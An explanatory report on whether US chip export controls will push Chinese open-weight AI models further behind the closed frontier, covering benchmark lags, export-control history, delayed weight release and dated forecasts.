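# Will chip shortages push Chinese open AI models further behind the frontier?

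## Open and closed models, chip controls and delayed release

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download, run and modify because its developer has published its trained parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to an input. A closed model stays on computers that its developer or a partner controls, and outsiders can use it only as a service. In 2026, most of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, while the strongest publicly available models are closed and American. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Chinese developers have still stayed within months of the frontier (the most capable models at a given date), and forecasters disagree about whether they can keep doing so with the chips they can get.

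Chinese companies release their models openly more often than American companies do, largely for financial reasons. Kyle Chan's *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026), testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, describes Chinese open release as a way to attract users, since developers anywhere can take a free model, adapt it and run it on their own machines. It also reports that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in downloads on Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models. American companies earn far more from paid access, so they have less reason to release their models openly. Exceptions include Google DeepMind's Gemma series, OpenAI's gpt-oss models and Nvidia's Nemotron family.

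### Training, inference and the chips behind them

Training sets a model's parameters. The developer first has the model predict enormous amounts of text and adjusts the parameters to reduce its errors. A later stage often uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Inference is running the trained model to produce answers. Training and inference both use compute, the processing capacity of chips, so a developer short of chips has to divide what it has between building the next model and serving customers on the current one.

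Less compute does not necessarily make a model proportionally weaker. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5, a closed model from August 2025, is about eleven times higher, though Epoch labels that estimate speculative. On Epoch's general capability index, Kimi K2.5 scores 148.2 and GPT-5 scores 150.0. One possible reason for the small gap is algorithmic efficiency. As the best known methods improve, developers need less compute to reach a given capability, and Moonshot's model came later. Another possible reason is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Much of the dispute over chips is about how much each contributes.

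The chips are hard to copy because making them depends on many separate industries. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) lists, besides the processors, high-bandwidth memory (fast memory that feeds the processor), design software, specialised chemicals and gases, the machines that print and etch the circuits, and packaging techniques that can raise a chip's performance. China's tightest constraint is lithography, the printing step, in which a machine projects the circuit pattern onto silicon with light. The finest patterns call for extreme ultraviolet light, and the Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that use it, cannot sell them to China.

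Chinese factories therefore use an older generation of machines and expose the same layer several times. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares the method to overlaying several coarse stencils to get one detailed image. It credits the method with enabling SMIC, one of China's two largest chip manufacturers, to make 7-nanometre chips in 2022. But the method sharply lowers the share of usable chips and raises the cost of each, as Chan told the committee, so making chips in volume is much harder for China than making a first working sample.

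Companies that face no export controls also compete for chips. According to Chan, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together plan to spend $650 billion in 2026, compared with about $53 billion over three years for Alibaba. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes export controls, assumes that chips are scarce. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires a company that wants to sell certain chips to China to certify that the sale will not delay any American customer's order or divert factory capacity from American buyers.

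Chip counts are a poor way to compare two countries' compute because some chips are several times more powerful than others. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) cites an estimate that Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, is six times less powerful than its H200. Analysts therefore convert a mixed stock of chips into a common unit, such as B300-equivalents, which is the number of Nvidia B300 chips that would have the same total processing speed.

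### Score gap, lag and two different comparisons

A score gap is the difference in benchmark points between the best closed model and the best open model on the same date. For example, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index when it came out on 20 April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, already on sale, scored 157.7, so the gap was 6.1 points. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4, and the gap grew to 7.8 points although the open model had not changed. Eight points is roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

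A lag is the number of months between a closed model reaching some level of capability and an open model reaching the same level. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) calculates it as D − T, where D is the open model's release date and T is the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least as high. For Kimi K2.6, that closed model is Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5 on 18 November 2025. The lag is therefore five months, and the release of GPT-5.5 Pro does not change it. But the lag is sensitive to small errors in the score. If Kimi K2.6 had scored 150.0, which is well inside Epoch's margin of error, the matching closed model would have been GPT-5, from August 2025, and the lag would have been more than eight months.

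The gap between open and closed models overlaps with the gap between Chinese and American models, but they are not the same. Kimi K2.6, Z.ai's GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 are both Chinese and open. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is American and open, while Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus are Chinese but available only as a service. Epoch estimates that open models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, and that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, though part of the difference comes from the different periods. Chip controls affect how far Chinese models trail American ones, but they affect the open–closed gap only while the best open models are Chinese. If an American company published the weights of a near-frontier model, the open–closed gap would nearly disappear while China's lag stayed the same. The open–closed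 gap would also grow if Chinese companies stopped publishing their weights, even without a chip shortage.

### US controls from October 2022 to December 2026

Export controls here are US rules that ban the supply of advanced chips, chipmaking tools or computing services to Chinese users, or require a licence for it. The US has both tightened and loosened these rules over time.

- On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued its first broad rules against China's advanced chip, supercomputer and chipmaking industries, which Berkeley Lab called unprecedented in a summary for its staff.
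- Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its banned A100 and H100 for China with slower links between chips, and DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model, according to the Congressional Research Service.
- In October 2023 the bureau extended the controls to those two chips, and Nvidia followed in November with the H20, which has fewer processing cores than the H100 but plenty of memory bandwidth and so suits inference better than training.
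- In December 2024 the bureau added high-bandwidth memory and further chipmaking tools.
- In January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that would also have limited Chinese use of data centres in third countries, and in May the new administration announced that it would not enforce it.
- In April 2025 the administration halted H20 sales, and by July, as Becher (2026), in *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*, recounts, it had reversed itself.
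- In August 2025 it approved the sales on condition that the US government receive 15% of the proceeds.
- In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security moved the much stronger H200 from a presumption of denial, under which it refuses licences by default, to case-by-case review.
- On 31 May 2026 the bureau confirmed, in guidance that the law firm Greenberg Traurig summarised, that sellers need a licence to supply a Chinese-headquartered company even at a site outside China.
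- On 17 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping H200-class chips to China after selling $2.4 billion worth in a single quarter, and according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) it gave no reason.
- On 19 November 2026 a new rule took effect that requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres anywhere in the world that supply "significant" computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

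The last step concerns remote access, which means renting chips in a data centre abroad without importing them. Unlike most of the other steps, a ban on renting can take away capacity that a company is using now. A ban on sales slows the arrival of new chips but lets a company keep those it already owns, so its effect on models builds up over years.

Tang and Tran cite reports that Beijing also restricts sales by approving foreign chip imports selectively, in some cases only for buyers who purchase a minimum share of Chinese chips. Chips that the bureau has licensed for sale may therefore still not reach Chinese buyers.

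### Delayed release and what a forecast must specify

This matters outside the chip trade partly because of a safety practice called delayed release. The developer publishes a model's weights only some time after building the model or first offering it as a service. While the model is available only as a service, the developer can watch for misuse, block users and patch faults, but it can't do any of this for downloaded copies. The delay also gives others time to prepare, for instance by fixing software that the model could help attack.

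In an October 2026 study, researchers used GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, to turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the fixes. They did this for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The study appears in *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's running list of its work.

But a developer that withholds its weights protects the public only until someone else publishes an equal model. Once a Chinese company does, anyone who wants the capability can get it, and further delay loses the first developer users without keeping the capability out of circulation. Withholding weights can therefore protect the public for no longer than other open models lag behind. A developer that plans to wait a year is relying on that lag lasting at least a year. If chip shortages lengthen the lag, a long delay becomes more useful.

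Much of the argument about whether chip shortages will push Chinese open models further behind the frontier is hard to settle because the forecasts are vague. A forecaster first has to specify which models are being compared. Chinese open models, all open models and all Chinese models can progress at different rates, and so can the public frontier and the models leading companies run internally. For delayed release, the relevant trailing group is all open-weight models, whoever made them.

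The estimated lag also depends on the measure. Epoch AI finds that open models trail by six to seven months in cyber capabilities, noticeably more than on its general index, and the larger figure is more relevant to a developer worried about hacking. Epoch AI also revises its index, so a model's score can differ between versions. DeepSeek-V3.2 scores 144.6 in the table for China and the United States and 146.5 in the later table for open and closed models, a difference that can shift the estimated lag by months.

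OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 and DeepSeek matched it with R1 in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months on one benchmark threshold. *How far behind are open models?* raises the question of which date that figure belongs to. It measures both how far behind DeepSeek was in January and how long OpenAI's lead would last from September. Developers need the second measure when deciding how long to withhold weights, but nobody can observe it at the time. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier by yaroslavvb's calculation. Claude Fable 5 stood at 60, and that lag doesn't show how long an open model would take to reach the same score.

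Finally, policy changes can make a forecast out of date. One made in May 2025 that assumed China would get no H20s was out of date by August. In November 2026, within days of the rule on overseas data centres, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). By then Nvidia had stopped shipping chips that it could still seek licences to sell, so it would help if forecasters stated the deliveries they expect along with the rules.

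A forecast that met these conditions might be that, if the November 2026 rule stays in force and Nvidia ships no more H200s to China, no Chinese open-weight model will have matched by 31 December 2027 the score that the best publicly available closed model held on 31 December 2026. Both scores would come from the same edition of Epoch's general index. This forecast implies a lag longer than twelve months, and one Chinese release could refute it.

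## How far Chinese open models trail the frontier, and how the gap has moved

In 2026, Chinese open-weight models have trailed publicly available closed models by one to ten months, depending on the test. Estimates based on a wide range of tasks mostly fall between four and eight months. The shortest lags come from an index built largely on public tests, and the longest from tests whose questions developers can't see in advance.

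The measured lag is about the same for Chinese open models as for all open models, because Chinese companies have made nearly all the open models that set new highs since Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024.

### Epoch AI's index

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index puts models on one scale even when they were tested on different benchmarks. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) explains that the index gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a. The difficulty is the capability a model needs to score 50%, and the slope is how sharply scores rise around that point. The predicted score is σ(a(C − D)), where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A statistical fit picks the values of C, D and a that best reproduce all the observed scores, so nobody has to weight the benchmarks by hand.

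In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models lagged the frontier by three months on average, or about seven points. Its average since January 2026 is four months, or eight points. That one-month increase is small compared with the swings between individual releases. Z.ai's GLM-5.1, released on 7 April 2026, scored 149.9 points, level with GPT-5 from eight months earlier. Thirteen days later Kimi K2.6 scored 1.7 points more, which cut the lag to five months. Lags calculated from single releases also run longer than Epoch AI's average for the same period, so a new model's figure can't simply be added to that series.

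Kimi K3 shows that the score gap can narrow while the lag hardly changes. Moonshot began offering the model as a service on 16 July 2026, and scaling01 calculated a preliminary score of 155.5 from early benchmark results. That was about 4.5 points below the 160 of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released in June. Kimi K2.6 had trailed by 6.1 points in April. But Kimi K3 came 5.3 months after the first closed model at its level, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February, compared with a lag of 5.0 months for Kimi K2.6.

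The lag measured by subtracting release dates did not shrink, because closed models advance in jumps. Kimi K2.6 scored between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and this method understates its lag by treating it as Gemini 3 Pro's equal, although it scored two points lower. Kimi K3 almost exactly matched GPT-5.3 Codex's score, so its lag was not understated in this way. If the frontier is assumed to have risen steadily between releases, Kimi K2.6 trailed by 6.8 months, while scaling01 estimates 5.3 months for Kimi K3, so the lag shortened by about a month and a half.

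That improvement is smaller than the uncertainty in Kimi K3's score, whose 90% interval runs from 153.9 to 158.2. In Epoch AI's May scores, the lower end matches a closed model from December 2025 and the upper end matches one from April 2026. The lag could therefore be between just under three months and just over seven.

### Public and private tests

DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, trailed the frontier by about two months on one estimate and eight on another. yaroslavvb used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a weighted average of benchmark scores, to match the model with Claude Sonnet 4.6, released 2.2 months earlier. That is the shortest lag in a series that begins in 2023. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran its own tests and matched the model with GPT-5, released about eight months earlier.

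CAISI's method resembles Epoch AI's but works with individual tasks. It estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty for each task, and the chance of success depends only on the difference between them. The five domains (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) count equally. A 200-point increase on the capability scale triples a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so on tasks where the Chinese model succeeds half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

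DeepSeek's own report used different benchmarks and put the model about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. CAISI committed to its list of tests before seeing any results. It also ran the model on servers it rented and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores, so a faulty setup is unlikely to explain the difference.

DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by much more on some tests than on others. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, the scores were 44% and 78%. On the semi-private version of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, they were 46% and 79%.

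Secrecy can't account for all of this, because the private tests also tend to be harder. The public science and mathematics tests are close to their ceiling, and a test can't show a wide gap when every model scores above 90%. CAISI's set of hard hacking challenges is public, yet the Chinese model scored only about 32% against 71%.

A broader comparison of 17 benchmarks gives the same ordering. In 2026, open models trailed closed ones by eight to ten months on the eight private benchmarks and by four to six months on the nine public ones. The comparison sets thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart. For each threshold that both kinds of model have crossed, the lag is the time between the first closed model to cross it and the first open one. The roughly 110 lags, each dated to the open model's release, were shortest around DeepSeek R1's release in January 2025 and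 have grown since.

The growth appears separately in the public and the private tests, which share no benchmarks, so a quirk of one test is unlikely to explain it. The data are still rough, because many of the older scores come from the developers themselves and not every benchmark covers every important model. The incomplete coverage meant that choosing which thresholds to count took judgement. Claude Opus 4.7 made most of those choices, and people overruled some of them.

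*Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* (2025) reports results up to mid-2025 on WeirdML, a private benchmark that asks models to write code for unusual machine-learning problems. The largest version of Llama 3.1 was the first open model to match GPT-4, more than a year after GPT-4's release. DeepSeek R1 came out only four months after o1-preview but did not quite match OpenAI's reasoning models on these tasks. Eleven months after o1-preview, no Chinese model had caught up with OpenAI, though several had caught up with DeepSeek.

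yaroslavvb's series points the other way. Its longest lag is 9.8 months, for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, and by spring 2026 the lag had fallen to between two and three and a half months. One reason for the disagreement is the starting point. DeepSeek V3 came out a month before R1, so a series that starts from V3 begins at a peak and one that starts from R1 begins at a trough. The choice of tests matters too, because most of the index that yaroslavvb used consisted of public tests.

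### Did Kimi K3 close the gap?

Kimi K3 was the most important Chinese release of July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, compared with 1.6 trillion for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's newest model, at front-end coding on Arena, a site that compares models head to head. Axios noted that American companies and policymakers had until then relied on estimates that China was six to twelve months behind.

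The gap also narrowed sharply on the Intelligence Index. In June, GLM-5.2 trailed Claude Fable 5 by nine points. A month later, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Kimi K3 at 57, which cut the gap to about three points. Using the same index, scaling01 calculates that Kimi K3 lags the frontier by 1.2 to 1.6 months, compared with 3.4 months for GLM-5.2.

Kimi K3 did less well on other tests. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. In the results Moonshot had published on 35 benchmarks, Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or work as an agent, and none tested cyber skills, biology or long documents. scaling01 concludes that Kimi K3 was comparable to the American frontier at coding but not overall.

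Open models had been gaining on the frontier in hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2 trailed the frontier by four to seven months, while earlier open models had trailed by six to ten. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated GLM-5.2's cyber skills on par with those of a closed model from four months earlier, and its overall capabilities on par with those of GPT-5.2, from six months earlier. Two months earlier, CAISI had put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind.

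*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 improved on GLM-5.2 but remained well short of the frontier. The agencies gave models 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and asked for working attacks. The best American models achieved the most serious outcome, running any code on the target machine, for 20 of the flaws on average, and Kimi K3 for none. In a simulated company network with a 32-step attack path, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole path in one of ten attempts, and the two strongest American models did so in six and seven.

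The agencies tested the American models with some safeguards switched off, so these comparisons measure what the models can do rather than what the public can get from them. Kimi K3 probably shortened the lag, clearly on the Intelligence Index and slightly on Epoch AI's index. In cyber, it improved on earlier open models but did not match the frontier.

### Readings since July

In October 2026 Moonshot followed with Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) gives its score on the Intelligence Index as 55. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, while Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both had 53. By that measure, an open model was about to overtake all but one of the best closed models.

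Four days later, Artificial Analysis released a new edition of its index, in which tests with private questions or answers carry 60% of the weight. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 58, GPT-6 Astra rose from 53 to 57, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 55 to 46. The gap between Claude and Kimi grew from three points to twelve, although the models had not changed. A harder scale would have lowered every model's score, so the new tests evidently measure something that the American models do better. Because the edition also replaced several tests with harder or more scientific ones, the change can't all be attributed to the private questions and answers.

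Kimi K3.1 Pro's results were very uneven. It scored 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work in a command-line terminal, which was the best score of any model. On a refined version of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions in many subjects, it scored 37%, compared with 68% for Claude Opus 5.5. On scientific research tasks in a terminal, it scored 34%, compared with 63% for GPT-6 Astra.

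At that point nobody outside Moonshot could download Kimi K3.1 Pro. The best models with public weights were GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, both at 32 points, 26 behind the leader. The gap for downloadable models was therefore more than twice the published twelve points. It fell to about twelve once Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights in early November, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported.

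The latest measurement of the gap is about three months. According to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a closed American model within 93 days on Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, which tracks capability over time on one continuous scale. That is longer than Kimi K3's month and a half on the older Intelligence Index, but the two scales differ too much to treat the increase as a trend. A model can be only three months behind and still trail by twelve points if closed models have recently improved quickly.

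Epoch AI's autumn estimates of the lag are longer. Besides the six to seven months on its cyber index, it found in September that open models trailed by about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of half-built IKEA furniture.

GLM-5.4 has no comparable score yet. Z.ai began offering it on 23 November 2026, and Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.4*, reports that the company will publish the weights only after "completing necessary safety hardening". Z.ai suggests that the 750-billion-parameter model performs like one with two to three trillion. But its published figures cover only a 30-billion-parameter test model, according to 송 (2026), in *즈푸 GLM-5.4, 7,500억 파라미터로 2조~3조급 성능 주장…수치는 30B 모델뿐*, an article on the Korean news site Wikitree.

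### Why the measured lag may be wrong

Most of the known biases make the lag look shorter than it is. Developers can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or by failing to filter the questions out of its training data. Private tests reduce this problem, but developers can still train on similar tasks. The lag may therefore be longer than any of these figures on work that resembles no benchmark.

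Distillation could have a similar effect. A distilled model may do well on the kinds of task that the stronger model's answers cover and worse on others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives this as a possible reason for Kimi K3's weak cyber results. scaling01 notes that Chinese companies have gained faster than American ones on the Intelligence Index since about autumn 2025. Large-scale distillation could explain this, but so could tuning to the index or the advantage of following a path that others have already found, and scaling01 doesn't treat the timing as good evidence of distillation.

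American companies also withhold some of their best models from the public. Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, and selected outside organisations got it in April. The public got a model of about the same level, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June. Once an open model reaches that level, its lag will be three and a half months shorter if counted from the public release than if counted from February. The public date is often the wrong one for a developer deciding how long to withhold weights, because the developer's own delay may begin when it finishes building the model.

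A few errors instead make Chinese models look further behind than they are. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run these models through outside hosting companies, and a faulty installation can lower the scores. Artificial Analysis considered this problem serious enough to launch an index in August that measures how much accuracy each host preserves. Some private tests are also not fully private. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, for example, which could have helped closed models reach high scores early and so lengthened the measured lag.

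The hardest problem in measuring the gap is that a lag's full length isn't known until an open model catches up. An average of completed lags leaves out those still running, so it can look short just when open models are slow to catch up. In August 2025, for example, it would have excluded the lag behind o1-preview on WeirdML, which had already lasted eleven months. By extending the Chinese trend on Epoch AI's scale, scaling01 expects a match for Claude Mythos Preview in March 2027, eleven months after its April 2026 announcement, with a 90% range of about nine to fourteen months. Kimi K3 had just closed a lag of about five months on the same scale.

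### The trend so far

The table gives lags in months for five Chinese open models. Ranges for Epoch AI's index use the dates of the closed models just above and just below the open one.

| Open model | First offered | Epoch AI's index | Artificial Analysis | CAISI, all domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 5.0–8.4 | – | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | – | 2.2 | 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | – | 3.4 | 6 |
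| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 4.4–5.3 | 1.2–1.6 | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 2026 | – | 3.1 (Progress Index) | – |

No column has enough entries to establish a trend, and the differences between columns are larger than the changes within them. Extrapolating doesn't help much, because the result depends on the index. In scaling01's extrapolation from data up to Kimi K3, Chinese models overtake American ones on the Intelligence Index in late 2027 but never catch up on Epoch AI's index. Both forecasts use data from the same companies and nearly the same months, so they differ because the indexes measure different things.

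The evidence is a little clearer over a longer period. Open models took more than a year to match GPT-4, and DeepSeek R1 cut the lag to about four months in January 2025. Since then, the lag has stayed short or shrunk on public tests but has probably grown on private ones. Private tests deserve more weight because developers have less opportunity to tune models to them. Their results suggest that open models in 2026 have trailed the frontier by roughly six to ten months in general capability, and that Kimi K3 narrowed the gap temporarily or modestly.

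The lag may have lengthened steadily since July, but this is unproven. The gap jumped from three points to twelve because the tests changed, and the cyber and furniture-assembly tests that showed longer lags in autumn have no earlier results for comparison. None of these measurements can show the effect of the November 2026 rule on overseas data centres, because Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights two weeks before the rule took effect.

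## The case that the gap will widen

Forecasters who expect the gap to widen accept that Chinese models have stayed within months of the frontier. But they think those models reflect the chip supplies of one or two years earlier, so the American advantage has yet to show its full effect. Their argument has four premises:

1. The supply of chips limits both the models a company can train and the experiments it can run to find better methods.
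2. America's supply of chips grows faster than China's.
3. The routes by which Chinese companies have made up the difference (smuggling, renting chips abroad and distillation) close.
4. A change in chip supply affects released models only after a delay.

The delay explains how the gap could be about to widen after staying short for so long. It also makes the argument hard to refute, because if the gap doesn't widen in a given year, supporters can say the effect is still to come. Forecasts with specific dates are a better test, and a few of those dates have now passed.

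### Why more chips should mean better models

*Global Compute and National Security* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that the country with the most compute can train the most advanced systems, serve them to the most users and run the experiments that lead to more efficient methods. It predicts that these advantages will reinforce one another, making it increasingly hard for other countries to catch up.

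A chip shortage might widen the gap less if it pushes Chinese developers to find methods that need fewer chips. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) argues that better methods multiply the effect of compute but can't replace it, and that finding them also takes a lot of compute.

Suppose one company has ten times as much compute as another, and both adopt a method that doubles what each chip can achieve. Both companies' effective compute doubles, so the ratio stays at ten to one. The ratio grows only if the company with more compute finds better methods first and keeps them to itself for a while. Anthropic expects this to happen more as AI models take over more of the research, because the company with the best models and the most chips to run them on would improve fastest.

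### Supply on each side

The case for faster American growth rests largely on comparing Nvidia with Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. The think tank CFR estimated that Huawei would produce about 5% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. CFR assumed that Huawei would make five times as many chips in 2027 as in 2025, but it would still fall further behind because Nvidia's output is growing even faster. Nvidia also keeps improving its designs. Epoch AI cites Nvidia's claim that its Rubin chips deliver 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as the previous generation, Blackwell.

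*Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) found that Chinese hardware had also been closing the gap on several measures of computing power and data transfer, though major bottlenecks remained. Both findings can be true because a country's total compute depends on how many chips its factories make as well as how good each chip is.

As long as Chinese developers can also get Nvidia chips, comparing Huawei with Nvidia is a poor guide to how much compute they have. Huawei's low figures matter most if they lose that access.

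### Whether the other routes are closing

The newsletter essay *AI* (Parekh, 2026) describes how the US government and American AI companies acted against smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation at the same time in November 2026. Anthropic had argued in May that Chinese companies were close to the frontier because of these three practices and their own talent. It also expects the measures to reinforce each other, because a company needs a certain amount of compute to make good use of a stronger model's outputs.

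Overseas data centres supplied roughly 30% of Chinese companies' AI compute before the new rule, according to an analyst quoted in *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026). The paper also quotes Benjamin Ho, a research strategist at Maybank, who expects Chinese companies to release new models much more slowly and the slowdown to worsen in the coming months. Tencent's president told investors that reduced access to advanced compute could make a future Hunyuan model take longer to develop.

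Ho expects the damage to be uneven. Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba invested early in data centres inside China, while start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax would have to rent capacity from those rivals. Moonshot makes some of the strongest open models, while Alibaba offers some of its best models only as a service, so the gap between open and closed models could grow by more than the gap between China and the United States. Sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute.

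A company that switches from two small improvements a year to one large one could still be as close to the frontier on release day as before. But it would be further behind on most other days, because its latest model would be older.

Press forecasts after the November rule have centred on a lag of nine months. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives nine months as the upper limit, and Parekh expects the American lead to grow to nine months from the current three to six. Whether that would be a wider gap depends on the test. Nine months is three times Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag on Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, but private tests already put open models six to ten months behind.

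### Why the effect comes late

Companies typically need six to twelve months to receive and install the chips they order. Developing, training and refining a model takes another six to eighteen months, so a chip sold today may not affect a released model for one to two and a half years. It can help with inference sooner, because it can serve customers as soon as it is installed.

Nvidia's Blackwell generation illustrates the delay. Xu (2024), in *The US-China AI Gap Widens in 2026*, expected the gap to grow once Blackwell chips came into service, more than a year after he wrote. The think tank IFP found that in December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still ran mainly on Hopper chips, the generation before Blackwell. Companies don't disclose every cluster, but the count suggests that most models released in 2025 relied little on Blackwell chips. That year's short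 lags are therefore weak evidence against Xu's argument.

According to an article republished in April by The Greek Courier (2026), Claude Mythos Preview was the first of a new group of models trained on next-generation chips. By Anthropic's measurements, it scored roughly eight points higher on a general capability scale than Claude Opus 4.6, which was two months older. A gain of that size had previously taken about half a year. We would expect this faster gain if the argument is right, but we can't separate the effect of new chips from that of better methods using one model.

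The length of the delay depends on what the government restricts:

- **Rented chips.** A ban can disrupt a project already under way. Z.ai had hoped to release GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters, by the end of 2026, and a source told The Business Times that the November rule could push it into the first quarter of 2027 or later.
- **Chip sales.** A ban imposed in 2025 would start to affect Chinese models in about 2027.
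- **Chipmaking tools.** A factory keeps the machines it already has, so a ban mostly limits later production lines and later generations of chips. Those chips then have to go through the same installation and training. A ban imposed in 2025 would start to reduce chip production in the late 2020s and affect models in about 2030.

The ban on extreme ultraviolet machines worked slowly. China lost access to them in 2019, and by about 2023 the loss was clearly holding back SMIC's production. Controls on servicing, which Anthropic also wants, could work faster because they would affect machines already in use.

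The delay also applies when the government loosens its rules. If chips take one to two and a half years to affect models, the H200-class chips that Nvidia sold to China in 2026 will still be helping Chinese developers in 2027 and 2028. If this delay explains the short lags so far, these purchases should also soften the effect of the November rule.

### Three forecasts and their results

| Forecast | Made | Horizon | Conditions | Expected gap |
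|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu | 14 October 2024 | 2026 | Blackwell chips come into service | Wider |
| CNAS | 29 July 2025 | No date | Technical trends hold and chip controls increasingly hinder China | Wider |
| Anthropic, first scenario | 14 May 2026 | 2028 | The US tightens controls and curbs distillation | 12–24 months and growing |
| Anthropic, second scenario | 14 May 2026 | 2028 | The US leaves the loopholes open or loosens controls | A few months |

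Xu's forecast covers 2026, which is nearly over, and the measurements give it little support. The best evidence for it is the one-month rise in Epoch AI's average lag for open models and the growth of lags on private tests. But the lags in yaroslavvb's series fell sharply between December 2024, shortly after Xu made the forecast, and spring 2026. Stanford's AI Index, which Fortune (2026) summarised, found that the American lead in Arena scores fell from more than 300 points in May 2023 to nearly zero by March 2026. This is weaker evidence than the lags, because much of the fall could have come before 2026 and because Arena measures which answers people prefer.

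Comparisons of public models could also miss some widening. According to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*, Tang Jie, chief scientist of Z.ai, warned that the gap "may in fact be widening" because American companies have many models they haven't released. Xu's forecast could therefore still be right about the models companies use internally, but outsiders have few ways to check.

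Xu's forecast depends most on the delay before Blackwell has an effect, because its distinctive claim is that this would happen in 2026. It also depends on Chinese companies having much less access to such chips. Xu wrote that Blackwell would turn the "chip war" into a "cloud war", and in 2026 Chinese companies were still renting restricted chips in data centres abroad. The timing may have been about right for American models, and Chinese companies may have kept up partly because they could use similar hardware.

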